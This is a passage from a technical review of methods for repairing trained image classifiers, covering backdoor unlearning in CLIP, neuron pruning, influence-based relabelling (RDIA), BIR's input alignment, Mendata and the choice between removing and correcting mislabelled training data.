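Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, remove a behaviour by first making it stronger. They work with CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. Their method, TBAR, fine-tunes the backdoored network θ_b on a small set of images that carry the trigger and the attacker's label, which gives new parameters θ_t. The difference between the two estimates the direction in which the backdoor lies, and TBAR moves the network the opposite way:

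θ_new = θ_b − α(θ_t − θ_b)

A validation set determines α, the size of the move. For a single small training step, the move is the same as gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the triggered images directly. Over many steps the two differ, because fine-tuning slows down as the loss approaches zero, while gradient ascent can continue without limit.

The tests of TBAR covered three image datasets and three kinds of trigger: a small patch, noise laid over the whole image and a slight warping. The attack had poisoned 3% of the training data, and TBAR used 2,000 triggered images. Before the repair, the trigger worked on 91% to almost 100% of images. Afterwards it worked on less than 2% in all nine combinations of dataset and trigger, and the networks kept about 95% to 99% of their accuracy on clean images.

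A direction estimated on one dataset also removed the same kind of backdoor from networks trained on two other datasets, even when the attacker's target label was different. The attack's success rate fell to about 5% or less, but in one case clean accuracy dropped from 74.81% to 62.91%. Using more triggered images did not clearly improve the results.

The hardest test used BadCLIP, an attack whose patch is optimised against CLIP. On the larger of two CLIP networks, the attack still worked 93.31% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning with 100,000 clean examples, and 73.63% of the time after CleanCLIP, a specialised defence. TBAR reduced the success rate to 0.14% with 1,500 triggered examples, while clean accuracy fell from 74.83% to 72.67%. The comparison favours TBAR because it was given the trigger and the other defences were not.

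Abdelraheem and colleagues therefore also tried TBAR with a trigger reconstructed by DECREE, a program that searches for a small pattern that makes the network represent all images similarly. On the smaller CLIP network, this reduced the success rates of three attacks to below 1%. On the larger one, the patch attack still worked 15.28% of the time. DECREE cannot detect BadCLIP, so an owner who does not know its trigger cannot use TBAR against it.

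When the trigger was known, gradient ascent did about as well as TBAR, although Pawelczyk and co-authors had found it inadequate on smaller networks. One or two passes through the triggered images could be enough to match TBAR, but clean accuracy often collapsed with further passes.

TBAR depends on the backdoor and the normal task being separable. Abdelraheem and colleagues define this as the backdoor's direction changing the network's behaviour only on triggered images, and the normal task's direction changing it only on clean ones. Swapped labels don't fit this definition, because a 1 labelled "7" is an ordinary picture of a 1. Subtracting what the network learns from such pictures would change its response to all 1s. That change might be an improvement, but the experiments cover only backdoors, and SSD's failure on confused classes is a reason for caution.

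### Pruning neurons before fine-tuning

In *Machine Unlearning for Robust DNNs*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead prune neurons, the units that each combine the previous layer's outputs into one number. Pruning a neuron means setting its incoming weights to zero. Their method needs no clean set and has three stages.

Jin and colleagues' method first separates good training examples from noisy ones. For each example, it calculates how much each pixel contributes to the prediction by adding up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Jin and colleagues expect noisy examples to produce unusual patterns, because the network has to rely on irrelevant details to fit them. A statistical model then divides the examples into two groups. A linear regression on the neurons' activations estimates which neurons respond most to the noisy group, and the method prunes those. Finally,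 it fine-tunes the smaller network on the good examples.

On CIFAR-10 with planted label errors, Jin and colleagues report accuracy about 10 percentage points higher than with standard retraining, and up to 47% less retraining time in some settings. These figures are for the whole procedure, so they do not measure how much pruning adds to fine-tuning on selected data.

Pruning may work better than fine-tuning alone because it can erase a memorised error that the remaining examples would never contradict. But a neuron that responds strongly to mislabelled 1s may also help the network recognise correctly labelled ones, and pruning it removes both functions. Separating the examples probably has the same weakness as self-influence, since a digit written in an uncommon way may also produce an unusual pattern of pixel contributions.

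## Keeping the useful part of flagged examples

Tanno and colleagues hypothesized that removing or correcting the harmful examples would repair the network, but they developed treatments that only remove them. Correction makes sense when the network can still learn something from a flagged example. The useful part may be the picture, if only the label is wrong, or the label, if only the pixels are damaged. An example flagged by mistake needs no change.

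The owner usually doesn't know which of these cases a flagged example belongs to, so correcting it requires a guess. A wrong guess can do more damage than removing the example, because it adds a false example as well as losing a true one.

### Relabelling by influence

*Resolving Training Biases via Influence-based Data Relabeling* (Kong, Shen and Huang, 2022) gives harmful examples new labels. Its method, RDIA, trains a network and computes each training example's total influence on the loss over a small clean set. It then relabels the examples whose influence exceeds a threshold α and retrains the network. The algorithm printed in the paper also drops examples whose influence is between zero and α.

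With two classes, the new label is simply the other class. Let p be the probability that the network gives to the example's present label. The loss is −log p with that label and −log(1 − p) with the other one, and the two gradients are related by

∇[−log(1 − p)] = −(p/(1 − p)) ∇[−log p]

The new label therefore pushes the network in exactly the opposite direction to the old one. Let Φ be the example's total influence, which is positive if the example is harmful, and let N be the number of training examples. Removal takes away the old push, while relabelling takes it away and adds the new one, so the estimated changes in the total loss on the clean set are

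removal: −Φ/N

relabelling: −Φ/N × (1 + p/(1 − p)) = −Φ/(N(1 − p))

Relabelling therefore always looks better than removal for an example with positive influence. Kong and colleagues prove this for the whole flagged set, assuming that the examples' influences add up. The estimated benefit of relabelling is 2.5 times that of removal at p = 0.6 and 100 times at p = 0.99, but a first-order estimate is unlikely to be accurate for such a large change.

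With K classes, the method has to spread the new label over K − 1 alternatives. If m is the present label, the new label gives m a weight of zero and every other class k a weight of

log(1 − p_m) / ((K − 1) log p_k)

These weights need not add up to one. Kong and colleagues chose them so that the loss equals −log(1 − p_m), as in the two-class case. For a 1 labelled "7", the new label therefore means only "not a 7".

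The equation above also holds for many classes, so RDIA pushes the network in the same direction as gradient ascent. But RDIA's push weakens as p_m approaches zero, so it avoids unlimited movement, which is one weakness of EWC-deletion.

Kong and colleagues first tested RDIA on ten datasets without adding any label errors. The table shows the average test loss over five runs for the two image datasets; lower is better. Logistic regression is a single-layer classifier whose training loss has only one minimum.

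| Task and classifier | No treatment | Removal | RDIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 or 7, logistic regression | 0.0245 | 0.0221 | 0.0207 |
| CIFAR-10, cat or dog, logistic regression | 0.5952 | 0.5946 | 0.5806 |
| MNIST, ten classes, three-layer network | 0.0283 | 0.0256 | 0.0251 |
| CIFAR-10, ten classes, three-layer network | 1.1641 | 1.1721 | 1.2631 |
| CIFAR-10, ten classes, eight-layer network | 0.7744 | 0.7859 | 0.6052 |

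With logistic regression, RDIA had the lowest loss, or tied for it, on nine of the ten datasets. But it made the three-layer CIFAR-10 network worse. Kong and colleagues explain that this network classifies CIFAR-10 poorly even when trained on clean data, which makes the harmful examples harder to identify. This is worrying for the use of RDIA in repair, because a network that needs repair already does badly on some inputs.

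### When relabelling harms benign examples

A further test shows how much damage wrong flags can do. The task was to tell 1s from 7s, using 11,684 MNIST training images with no planted errors. Relabelling the 71 most harmful images lowered the test loss from 0.0245 to 0.0207. With a lower threshold, RDIA relabelled 530 images, or 4.5% of the data, and the loss rose to 0.0903. Nearly all of those 530 images must have had correct labels originally. When Kong and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels, RDIA relabelled 1,804 images at the same low threshold, and the loss fell from 0.2567 to 0.0392.

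The size of the pushes explains why a wrong flag does so much harm. Suppose the network gives "7" a probability of 0.95 for a correctly labelled picture of a 7. Removing the picture takes away a push of 0.05 towards "7". Relabelling it takes away that push and also adds a push of 0.95 away from "7", so the total change is 20 times as large. RDIA's advantage on mislabelled examples comes from the same factor, 1/(1 − p), where p is the probability of the original label, so RDIA cannot avoid this risk without losing that advantage.

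A rough calculation gives the precision above which relabelling is better than removal. In the earlier scoring example, the base model gave a probability of 0.6 to the wrong label of a 1 and 0.7 to the right label of a similar picture. Relabelling then adds a push of 0.6 in the right direction for each mislabelled picture and 0.7 in the wrong direction for each correctly labelled one. If equal pushes do equal good and harm, relabelling is better when more than 54% of the flagged images are mislabelled. The hand-checked set of 600 digits is above this level, with a precision of 65%, but the set that BIR flagged on CIFAR-10 with a threshold of zero is below it, with a precision of at most 30%.

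Changing a few labels can change a network a lot. Yang, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, found that relabelling fewer than 2% of the training points was always enough to reverse a chosen prediction. In the digit example, 2% of the training set is only 54 images. However, Yang, Xu and Yu studied two-class models with convex loss and picked the points deliberately, so accidental errors should do much less damage.

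RDIA also needs a reasonably large clean set. When 40% of the labels were flipped in the task of telling 1s from 7s, using 100 clean images reduced the test loss from 0.5219 to 0.3430, and using 1,000 reduced it to 0.0847. With 100 images, the loss on the clean set was 0.0679, about a fifth of the test loss. Kong and colleagues used the clean set both to compute influence and to choose α, so the loss on it is far too low an estimate of the repaired network's loss on new images.

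Computing the influences took seven to nine hours for the larger CIFAR-10 network. A faster variant, RDIA-LS, instead treats the examples with the highest loss in each training batch as mislabelled and replaces their loss with −log(1 − p). This took less than a second. High loss means p is small, so the new push is small too. For a benign example with p = 0.05, the push is only 0.05, so RDIA-LS pushes much less on benign examples than RDIA does.

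On CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels wrong, RDIA-LS reached 77.26% accuracy. A method that drops the high-loss examples reached 70.91%, and SIGUA, which uses gradient ascent on them, reached 74.43%. But the difference between RDIA-LS and SIGUA almost disappeared on Clothing1M, a collection of clothing photographs with real label errors, where RDIA-LS reached 69.64% and SIGUA 69.35%, with standard deviations of 0.14 and 0.41 points. These results come from training new networks from scratch, so they are weak evidence about repairing an existing one.

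### Alignment in BIR

BIR changes the image as well as the label. To guide the change to the image, it treats the clean-updated model as an energy-based model, which assigns every input a number called its energy. The energy should be low for plausible inputs and high for implausible ones.

An ordinary classifier already contains the ingredients. For each image x it computes a raw score, or logit, f_k(x) for every class k, and converts the logits to probabilities:

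p(k | x) = exp f_k(x) / Σⱼ exp fⱼ(x)

Adding the same number to every logit leaves these probabilities unchanged, so classification doesn't depend on the overall level of the logits. The energy-based reading does use this level. It takes exp f_k(x) to be proportional to the probability of meeting image x together with class k. Summing over the classes gives the probability of the image alone:

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z, where E(x) = −log Σ_k exp f_k(x)

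The constant Z is a sum over all possible images, which nobody can compute. But Z is the same for every image, so it doesn't affect the direction in which p(x) rises fastest. Alignment and repair then take three steps.

1. Move the image one gradient step towards lower energy: x′ = x − α∇ₓE(x). Here α is a step size, and the gradient is with respect to the pixels instead of the parameters.
2. Give the new image a soft label, which is a probability for each class instead of a single class. The soft label is the clean-updated model's prediction, p(k | x′).
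3. Train the selected layers on the aligned examples together with an equal number of unflagged ones.

Differentiating the energy shows what the first step does to an image:

−∇ₓE(x) = Σ_k p(k | x) ∇ₓf_k(x)

The step raises a weighted average of the logits, with most of the weight on the classes to which the model already assigns high probability. If the clean-updated model assigns nearly all the probability for a picture to the digit 1, the step raises the picture's logit for that digit.

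This does not guarantee a better picture, since the fast gradient sign method also shifts pixels along a gradient and produces adversarial images. The energy may also be a poor guide, because adding the same function of x to every logit would change the energies without changing the predicted probabilities or the cross-entropy loss. Ordinary classifier training therefore does not favor low energy for plausible images, although the network may still assign it.

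### Three labels worked by hand

Suppose there are three classes, "1", "7" and one other, and a picture of a 1 has the label "7". After the input step, the clean-updated model gives the picture logits of 4, 1 and 0 for these classes. Their exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3. Dividing each by the total gives a new label of 0.94 for "1", 0.05 for "7" and 0.02 for the third class.

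Suppose that, for the same picture, the base model gives probabilities of 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10. The push on each logit is the new label's probability for that class minus the base model's. The table compares the pushes from different treatments at these probabilities. It ignores the small change to the image and uses the loss −log(1 − p) for RDIA.

| Treatment | Push on "1" | Push on "7" | Push on the third class |
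|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the label "7" | −0.30 | +0.40 | −0.10 |
| Removal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RDIA | +0.45 | −0.60 | +0.15 |
| Alignment | +0.64 | −0.55 | −0.08 |
| Correct label "1", set by hand | +0.70 | −0.60 | −0.10 |

Alignment has nearly the same effect as correcting the label by hand. RDIA also pushes the network away from "7", but it raises the network's output for the third class too, because its only information is that "7" is suspect.

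Alignment hardly changes a correct label if the clean-updated model recognises the image. Suppose BIR wrongly flags an ordinary 7, and the model's logits are 5 for "7", 1 for "1" and 0 for the third class. The new label is 0.98 for "7", so training on the example has nearly the same effect as before, whereas RDIA would have changed the label to "not a 7".

The outcome is much worse when the clean-updated model is wrong. Suppose the clean set contains no barred sevens, and the model gives one of them logits of 2 for "4", 1 for "7" and 0 for another digit. The new label is 0.67 for "4" and 0.24 for "7". This replaces a correct label with a mostly wrong one, and the network learns to classify barred sevens as 4s.

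Such errors are probably more common in the flagged set than elsewhere, because BIR uses the same model to flag examples and to relabel them. If the clean update made the model worse at reading barred sevens, BIR is more likely both to flag these images and to label them wrongly. Removing them would at least avoid teaching the network the error, and any unflagged barred sevens would still train the network against the error.

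### Why the threshold hardly matters

The number of examples BIR flags hardly affects the repaired network's accuracy. Huang and colleagues tried five flagged-set sizes with ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, on CIFAR-10 with label errors. Accuracy stayed between 82.98% and 83.26%, a range of 0.28 points, which is smaller than the standard error of about 0.4 points for a single accuracy measured on 10,000 test images.

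This is an advantage because the owner of a network rarely knows how many examples to flag. The digit examples suggest a reason for it. A looser threshold mostly adds benign images, and if the clean-updated model classifies them correctly, their labels stay almost the same, so wrongly flagging an image does little harm, unlike with removal or RDIA.

But accuracy would also stay flat if most of the improvement came from training on the clean set and the aligned examples had little effect. Distinguishing these explanations would require the clean-updated model's accuracy before it trained on any aligned examples.

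### Separation or distillation

Huang and colleagues claim that BIR separates useful content from harmful content. This fits a mislabelled 1, where the wrong label is replaced and the picture is kept. It fits damaged images less well. In a noisy photograph of a cat labelled "cat", the label is the useful part, and alignment replaces it with a prediction made from the noisy picture. If the clean-updated model gives 0.5 to "cat" and 0.4 to "dog", the new label is less informative than the original. Alignment would help only if one gradient step on the pixels removed enough noise to make up for the worse label.

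The procedure resembles knowledge distillation, in which one network, the student, learns to match the output probabilities of another, the teacher. Here the clean-updated model is the teacher, and it provides soft labels for the flagged images. These labels reflect the teacher's predictions, whether right or wrong. The procedure does not test which part of an example is harmful.

The effect of the new labels also depends on the parameters the network starts from. The table shows the pushes on the base model, whose predictions differ from the new labels. A network that starts from the clean-updated parameters already fits those labels almost perfectly, so they push it little at first. In that case, they would mainly keep its predictions on the flagged images from changing while it trains on the unflagged ones, some of which still have wrong labels.

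Distillation may still be a good way to repair a network. In the digit example, adding 600 flagged images with soft labels to the 300 clean ones gives the network many more images to learn from, and a student can do better than its teacher if the teacher's errors are not too systematic. Whether distillation explains the gains matters in practice because, if it does, the input step may be unnecessary. The owner could then give soft labels to any images from the same source, including unlabeled ones.

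Four comparisons would settle most of this:

- the clean-updated model before any training on aligned examples
- new labels with the original images
- new images with the original labels
- soft labels on randomly chosen training images instead of flagged ones

Huang and colleagues' tables don't include the clean-updated model's accuracy or the separate effects of changing the input and the label. Other groups have probably not filled this gap, since the paper had only one citation in Scopus as of May 2026. The evidence so far therefore supports BIR as a complete procedure better than the idea of separating the useful part of an example from the harmful part.

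### Using the old label as evidence

BIR ignores the original label when it calculates the new one, although even an unreliable label contains information. One way to use it is a noise transition matrix, a table of the probabilities T(k, m) that an image of class k has the label m. Kong and colleagues compared RDIA-LS with two methods that estimate such a matrix. By Bayes' rule, and assuming that labelling errors depend only on the true class, the probability that an image with the label m really belongs to class k is proportional to

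p(k | x) × T(k, m)

In the digit example, about 40% of the 1s and 60% of the 7s have the label "7". Suppose 1% of each other digit also have that label, to allow for occasional errors. For the barred seven, the clean-updated model's probabilities were 0.67 for "4", 0.24 for "7" and 0.09 for another digit. Multiplying these by the matrix and rescaling gives a probability of 0.95 for "7". The label is probably right after all, because people rarely label a 4 as "7" in this dataset.

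The same calculation barely affects the mislabelled 1, whose probability of being a 1 falls from 0.94 to 0.93, because swaps between 1 and 7 are common and the old label is therefore weak evidence. Using the matrix thus protects the barred seven without undoing the correction to the 1. An owner can estimate the common confusions by checking a random sample of the training data by hand, though rare ones require a large sample.

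The calculation relies on the model's probabilities being roughly right, which is doubtful for an image unlike anything in the clean set. It also relies on labeling errors depending only on the class, but human errors also depend on the image. In Kong and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels wrong, F-correction, a method based on a transition matrix, reached 80.91% accuracy, compared with 82.94% for RDIA-LS. With 60% wrong, it reached 57.51%, compared with 67.52%. But they flipped labels to every other class with equal probability, so the matrix contained no information about which errors were more likely. The matrix should be more useful in the digit example, where the errors involve only two pairs of digits.

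### Dropping the label and keeping the image

Semi-supervised learning trains a network on some labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. To repair a network this way, its owner can delete the labels of the flagged examples and keep their images. *DivideMix* (2020), by Li, Socher and Hoi, applies this idea to training with noisy labels. It splits the training examples by their loss, treats the low-loss group as labelled and the high-loss group as unlabelled, and uses predictions from the networks being trained as labels for the second group.

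DivideMix trains two networks at once, and each uses its losses to split the data into likely clean and likely mislabelled examples for the other. This makes it harder for a network to reinforce its own mistakes, a risk in BIR because it uses one model for both flagging and relabelling. DivideMix needs no clean set, but it trains new networks instead of repairing an existing one. Splitting by loss would also be less reliable for a base model that has already memorised the wrong labels.

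Part of the approach carries over to repair. The owner can flag examples with the loss-change score, discard their labels, and have several clean-updated models guess new ones, each model trained on a different part of the clean set. Many semi-supervised methods also use a guessed label only if the network is confident about it. With a confidence cut-off of 0.9, the owner would keep the new label for the mislabelled 1 (0.94) and reject the one for the barred seven (0.67). Rejecting the label removes the image from training, which is better than training on the wrong label. However, the cut-off doesn't catch confident mistakes, and any gap in the clean set would affect all the models.

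### Correcting only the input

*Mendata* (Huang, Gong and Reiter, 2023) changes the images and leaves the labels alone. It is meant for data that somebody manipulated before a company collected it, for example to plant a backdoor. It assumes the company assigns or checks the labels itself, so only the images can be wrong. The method starts with a mostly clean reference set, which can come from a trusted source or an imperfect detector. It then makes small changes to all the other images until, as a group, they resemble the reference set.

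Mendata measures resemblance by the Wasserstein distance, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, as if both were piles of earth. It compares features instead of raw pixels, using a separate network that summarises each image. If δ stands for the changes to the images, the method minimises

Wasserstein distance between the two sets of features + λ × size of δ

The first term aims to remove the hidden property, and the second keeps the images useful. A larger λ allows smaller changes.

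The distance is hard to compute directly, so Mendata trains another network, h, to estimate it. h gives each image a score, and the difference between two images' scores may not exceed the distance between the images. Under this restriction, the largest possible difference between the two sets' average scores equals the Wasserstein distance. Mendata alternates between training h to increase the difference in average scores and adjusting the images to reduce it.

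In the one-parameter task, the harmful points have mean 2 and the clean points have mean 0, with equal variance. Subtracting 2 from every harmful point makes the two distributions match. The average of all 1,000 training points then falls from about 0.2 to about 0, as it would without the harmful points, but the model has 100 more points to learn from. This is an ideal case because the harmful points differ from the clean ones only by a constant shift.

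Huang, Gong and Reiter report that Mendata removed the hidden properties while keeping accuracy high, even when the reference set contained a small share of poisoned images. They compared it with Friendly Noise, which adds as much noise to each image as it can without changing the prediction of a network trained on the manipulated data. At similar accuracy, networks trained on Mendata's images were more likely to be free of the hidden property. Mendata also erased marks that people put into their images to detect unauthorised use in training, so it can harm the people who supplied the data.

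Mendata would not help with the digit example, a 1 labelled "7", because the picture is an ordinary 1 and the distance between image features does not depend on the label. Mendata suits a noisy cat image with a correct label better than BIR does, because Mendata keeps the label. But if the reference set has no barred sevens, Mendata may make them look like something else.

### Correcting a single annotation

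If each training example is described in more detail, one can correct a smaller part of it. A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people understand and then predicts the class from those concepts alone. For example, a digit classifier might predict whether a picture has a closed loop or a crossbar before it predicts the digit. Each training example then has a label for every concept as well as for the class, and any of these labels may be wrong.

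Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models*, repair a concept bottleneck model after someone corrects individual concept labels. They point to medical imaging, where images are expensive to collect and one wrong annotation doesn't justify discarding the whole example. If an annotator missed the crossbar on several handwritten sevens, for instance, the owner would correct only the crossbar label and keep the picture, the class label and the other concept labels.

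The repair has two stages. The first updates the concept predictor, whose parameters are g, with an influence function:

g_new = g − H⁻¹ Σ [gradient with the corrected label − gradient with the old label]

The sum covers only the corrected concept labels, and H is the Hessian of the concept loss. This replaces one gradient with another, as RDIA does, except that a person supplies the new label.

The second stage updates the class predictor, which takes the concept predictor's outputs as its inputs. Those outputs may have changed for every training example, including correctly annotated ones, so this update uses the whole training set. It takes one Newton step towards the parameters that would best fit the new outputs. Lin and colleagues use EK-FAC to approximate the Hessian.

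A doctor using a concept bottleneck model can overrule a wrong concept during a prediction and see how the diagnosis changes. But this doesn't change the concept predictor, which may make the same mistake on the next patient. Lin and colleagues' method changes the predictor.

Correcting a single annotation avoids much of the guesswork in BIR and RDIA, because the owner knows which part of the example is wrong and what should replace it. But it requires concept labels for the training data, which ordinary image collections such as CIFAR-10 lack, and an expert to correct them. The update is still a first-order estimate of retraining, and it is likely to be less accurate when there are many corrections or the network is deep.

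## Removal compared with the alternatives when most data is benign

Correcting flagged examples takes more work than removing them, and is worthwhile only if removal would discard good data that matters. That depends on how much of the flagged set is benign and how much benign data would remain without it. These two factors can conflict, because the flagged set may be mostly benign, which favors correction, while plenty of benign data remains elsewhere, which favors removal.

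Suppose a method flags 600 images with 50% precision, so 300 of them are benign. If the training set has only 900 benign images, removal discards a third of them. If it has 37,800, as in Huang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test with label errors, removal discards less than 1%, and the network still has many similar photographs to learn from. A large benign share in the flagged set therefore favors correction over removal, but less so when the rest of the training set has plenty of benign data.

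### Error bounds for a simple task

Huang and colleagues support BIR with error bounds for normally distributed data. One can derive a version of these bounds for the one-parameter task. That task has n good points with mean μ and m harmful points with mean μ + Δ, both groups with standard deviation σ. The estimate of μ is the average of the training points.

The average of N independent normal points lies within cσ/√N of its expected value with probability at least 1 − δ, where c = √(2 ln(2/δ)). At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and c is about 2.72. Keeping the harmful points also moves the expected value of the average by mΔ/(n + m). Suppose alignment shifts every harmful point towards the good ones but leaves them off by d. The three error bounds are then

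keep: mΔ/(n + m) + cσ/√(n + m)

remove: cσ/√n

align: md/(n + m) + cσ/√(n + m)

The table gives their values at 95% confidence for σ = 1 and Δ = 2.

| | 900 good, 100 harmful | 100 good, 100 harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | 0.286 | 1.192 |
| Remove | 0.091 | 0.272 |
| Align perfectly (d = 0) | 0.086 | 0.192 |
| Largest d at which alignment beats removal | 0.046 | 0.16 |

The bound for perfect alignment is about 5% lower than the bound for removal with 900 good points, and about 29% lower with 100. Removal gets most of the benefit in both cases. The harmful points start two standard deviations away, so to improve on removal, alignment must eliminate about 98% of the shift with 900 good points and 92% with 100.

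These are upper limits on the error, and comparing upper limits can be misleading. The mean squared error gives a different condition, which is that alignment beats removal if

d < σ√(1/n + 1/m)

or about 0.105 and 0.141 in the two cases. The right-hand side is also the standard error of the difference between the two groups' averages. An offset small enough for alignment to win is therefore usually too small to notice in the training data, and the owner has to rely on the clean set to get the shift right.

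Alignment is redundant in this task. Suppose the owner has 100 clean points and shifts the harmful points until their average equals the clean average. The final estimate is the same as after removing the harmful points and adding the 100 clean ones. With only 30 clean points, alignment is worse than plain removal because it gives the average of 30 points the weight of 100. Real images are different because a mislabelled picture of a 1 shows a shape that may not be in the clean set. Still, the example shows that a gain from clean data can easily be mistaken for a gain from alignment.

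By the same formulas, with 900 good and 100 harmful points, the bound for removal stays below the bound for keeping everything until only about 90 good points are left. Removal could therefore discard some 800 good points by mistake and still be the better choice. This assumes that the discarded good points are a random sample, but a detector tends to flag the ones that look most like the harmful points, and removing those biases the estimate. For example, refitting without all 478 points above a threshold of zero moved the estimate to −0.68.

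### Treatments with an imperfect flagged set

Huang and colleagues gave every method the same flagged set to compare treatments separately from detection. One version of the set contained exactly the corrupted examples, and in the other a quarter of the examples were clean. The table shows test accuracy on MNIST with label errors.

| Treatment | Perfect flagged set | Flagged set 25% clean |
|---|---|---|
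| Fine-tuning on the rest | 95.56% | 88.18% |
| EWC-deletion | 95.10% | 87.74% |
| RDIA | 95.70% | 84.86% |
| BIR | about 95.7% | about 95.7% |

With perfect flags, all four treatments work about equally well, so correcting the labels is barely better than leaving the examples out. With imperfect flags, BIR works far better than the others. At first sight, this is what the argument against removal predicts.

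However, the imperfect set probably both includes clean examples and misses corrupted ones. In their main experiments, Huang and colleagues always flagged as many examples as were corrupted. If they did the same here, replacing a quarter of the flagged examples with clean ones would also leave a quarter of the corrupted examples in the training data. With 432 mislabelled images among 2,700, as in the digit example, removal would discard 108 correctly labelled images and miss 108 mislabelled ones.

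Losing the good images can't explain a fall of more than seven points. The lost images are under 5% of the correctly labelled ones, and even if the error rate were inversely proportional to the number of correctly labelled images, it would rise only from 4.4% to about 4.7%. The missed labelling errors are a more plausible cause, since about 15% of the labels in the affected classes would still be wrong.

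The similar falls for fine-tuning and EWC-deletion (7.38 and 7.36 points) also suggest that the benign images flagged by mistake were not the main problem. Fine-tuning only leaves these images out, while EWC-deletion pushes the network away from their correct labels, so EWC-deletion should have fallen further if they were. RDIA, which relabels them, fell by 10.84 points, so wrong flags probably account for part of its loss.

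The test is therefore better evidence that BIR tolerates missed errors than that removal discards too much good data. BIR trains on the aligned examples and an equal number of unflagged ones. If alignment gives every flagged image the right label, about 2.4% of the labels in that mixture are wrong, half the share in fine-tuning on the unflagged examples alone. The corrected 1s also contradict the remaining 1s labelled "7".

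BIR is also the only one of the four that trains on information from the clean set. RDIA uses the clean images to decide what to relabel but does not train on them. About 120 of the 300 clean digits would belong to the four affected classes, slightly more than the 108 wrong labels left in the data. Fine-tuning on the remaining data plus the clean set would have been a fairer baseline.

Two other flagged sets would separate the two kinds of error, flagging benign images and missing mislabelled ones. One would contain all 432 mislabelled images and 144 benign ones, so a quarter of it would be benign. The other would contain only 324 of the mislabelled images and no benign ones.

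BIR's advantage is much smaller on CIFAR-10 with label errors, which has far more benign data. With the imperfect set, fine-tuning reached 83.18% accuracy overall and BIR 82.88%, a difference smaller than the standard error of either figure on 10,000 test images. On the affected classes, BIR reached 70.20% and fine-tuning 66.25%. If four of the ten classes are affected, BIR must have been about three points worse than fine-tuning on the other six. Which method is better then depends on how much mistakes in each group of classes matter to the user.

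Retraining without any of the corrupted images reached 88.18%, at least five points above both repairs. This required knowing exactly which images to leave out, so it isn't a practical alternative to BIR in this test. But it shows that 37,800 correctly labelled images are enough to train a much better network than either repair produced, without recovering anything from the other 7,200.

Huang and colleagues' comparisons have no error bars. The difference of about four points on the affected classes is too large to be explained by the choice of test images, since its standard error is about one point. It is unknown how much the difference would vary between training runs or with a different clean set.

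### Removal when plenty of benign data remains

More recent work directly measures the harm from losing training data. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) further trained two kinds of network pretrained on ImageNet, using data with wrong labels, until the networks had memorised nearly all of the errors. The researchers then removed the examples their detector flagged and repeated the training.

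Their detector needs no clean set. For each example, it records how the gradient is spread across the parameters, ignoring its overall size, and compares this pattern with the average pattern for each class. It then tries the other class whose average is closest, and flags the example if it fits that class better than its own label. On the "Worst" labels of CIFAR-10N, it found 72% of the wrong labels for one network and 61% for the other, with a precision of at least 97%.

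Retraining without the flagged examples raised accuracy in all 22 combinations of network and noisy data, by 11.6 points on average. As a control, Li and colleagues removed the same number of examples at random, which changed accuracy by between −1.7 and +1.8 points. In the tests with 60% random label errors on CIFAR-10, they discarded about half of the training set. Random removal leaves the share of wrong labels unchanged, so the control isolates the effect of having less data, which was small. Having less data would probably reduce accuracy more in networks trained from scratch, which have to learn everything from these images.

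One of their datasets, Food-101N, matches the proportions of BIR's imperfect test. It contains food photographs from the web, with labels taken from search queries. Of the images the detector removed, 73% to 77% were mislabelled and the rest were correctly labelled, but removal still raised accuracy. The training set had 52,867 images, about 20 times as many as BIR's MNIST test, and most of its correctly labelled images remained after removal.

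Li and colleagues also tried confident learning, which trains four more networks and checks each label against the predictions of a network that did not see it in training. It was less precise than their own detector (84.6% on average, against 93.7%) and removed up to 2.8 times as many examples. Retraining still gave almost the same average accuracy, 90.3% with confident learning and 90.2% with the detector. The extra errors that confident learning found seem to have made up for the extra good data it lost. Removing the examples with the highest loss gave an accuracy of 85.8%. This method removed as many examples as the detector, but its precision was 75.3%, so it lost more good examples and missed more bad ones.

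Correcting labels automatically would have been risky here. The detector also proposes a new label for each example. In the median setting, the proposed label was correct for 73% of all mislabelled examples, whether flagged or not. If that rate held for the flagged examples, relabelling would replace more than a quarter of the errors with new ones. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) warns that relabelling can fail to correct errors or introduce new ones, although its comparison assumes that every detected error gets its true label.

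If errors are very rare, removing or relabeling them may have little effect. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) describes a dataset of 870,514 apps labeled by whether Google removed them. Three detectors agreed on 7,598 suspected errors, under 1% of the data. Removing suspected errors never raised the AUC above its original value of about 0.79. Flipping the labels of those 7,598 apps also had almost no effect, and the largest change in any test was a loss of 0.0055. The study attributes these results partly to the small number of errors and partly to the useful information in the apps dropped from the data. But the test labels contain the same kinds of errors as the training labels, so a real improvement might not have raised the measured score.

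de Santana and Cordeiro (2026), in *Forget or Fine-tune?*, compared retraining with five unlearning methods, all given the corrupted examples in advance. In one test on CIFAR-10, 40% of the labels in certain classes moved to a similar class, much as in the digit example. The base model reached 89.36%, fine-tuning on the remaining data 92.79% and retraining 93.27%. Fine-tuning took less than a minute.

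Fine-tuning did less well when the chance of an error depended on the picture, as it does with human annotators. On CIFAR-100 with 30% errors of this kind, it reached 61.43% accuracy, while a method that gives every flagged example a random label reached 65.08%. Random labels contain no information about the right answer, so the advantage must come from breaking the memorised link between the picture and the wrong label. BIR's new labels also break this link, so part of BIR's advantage over fine-tuning might remain even if its labels were uninformative.

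On real errors, the choice of method mattered less. With all 310,009 images of Food-101N, the base model reached 71.30% accuracy. Retraining raised this to 74.19% in 422 minutes, random labelling to 73.10% in 41 minutes, and fine-tuning to 72.84% in 36 minutes. Each result comes from a single run, so the 0.26-point gap between the last two is probably meaningless.

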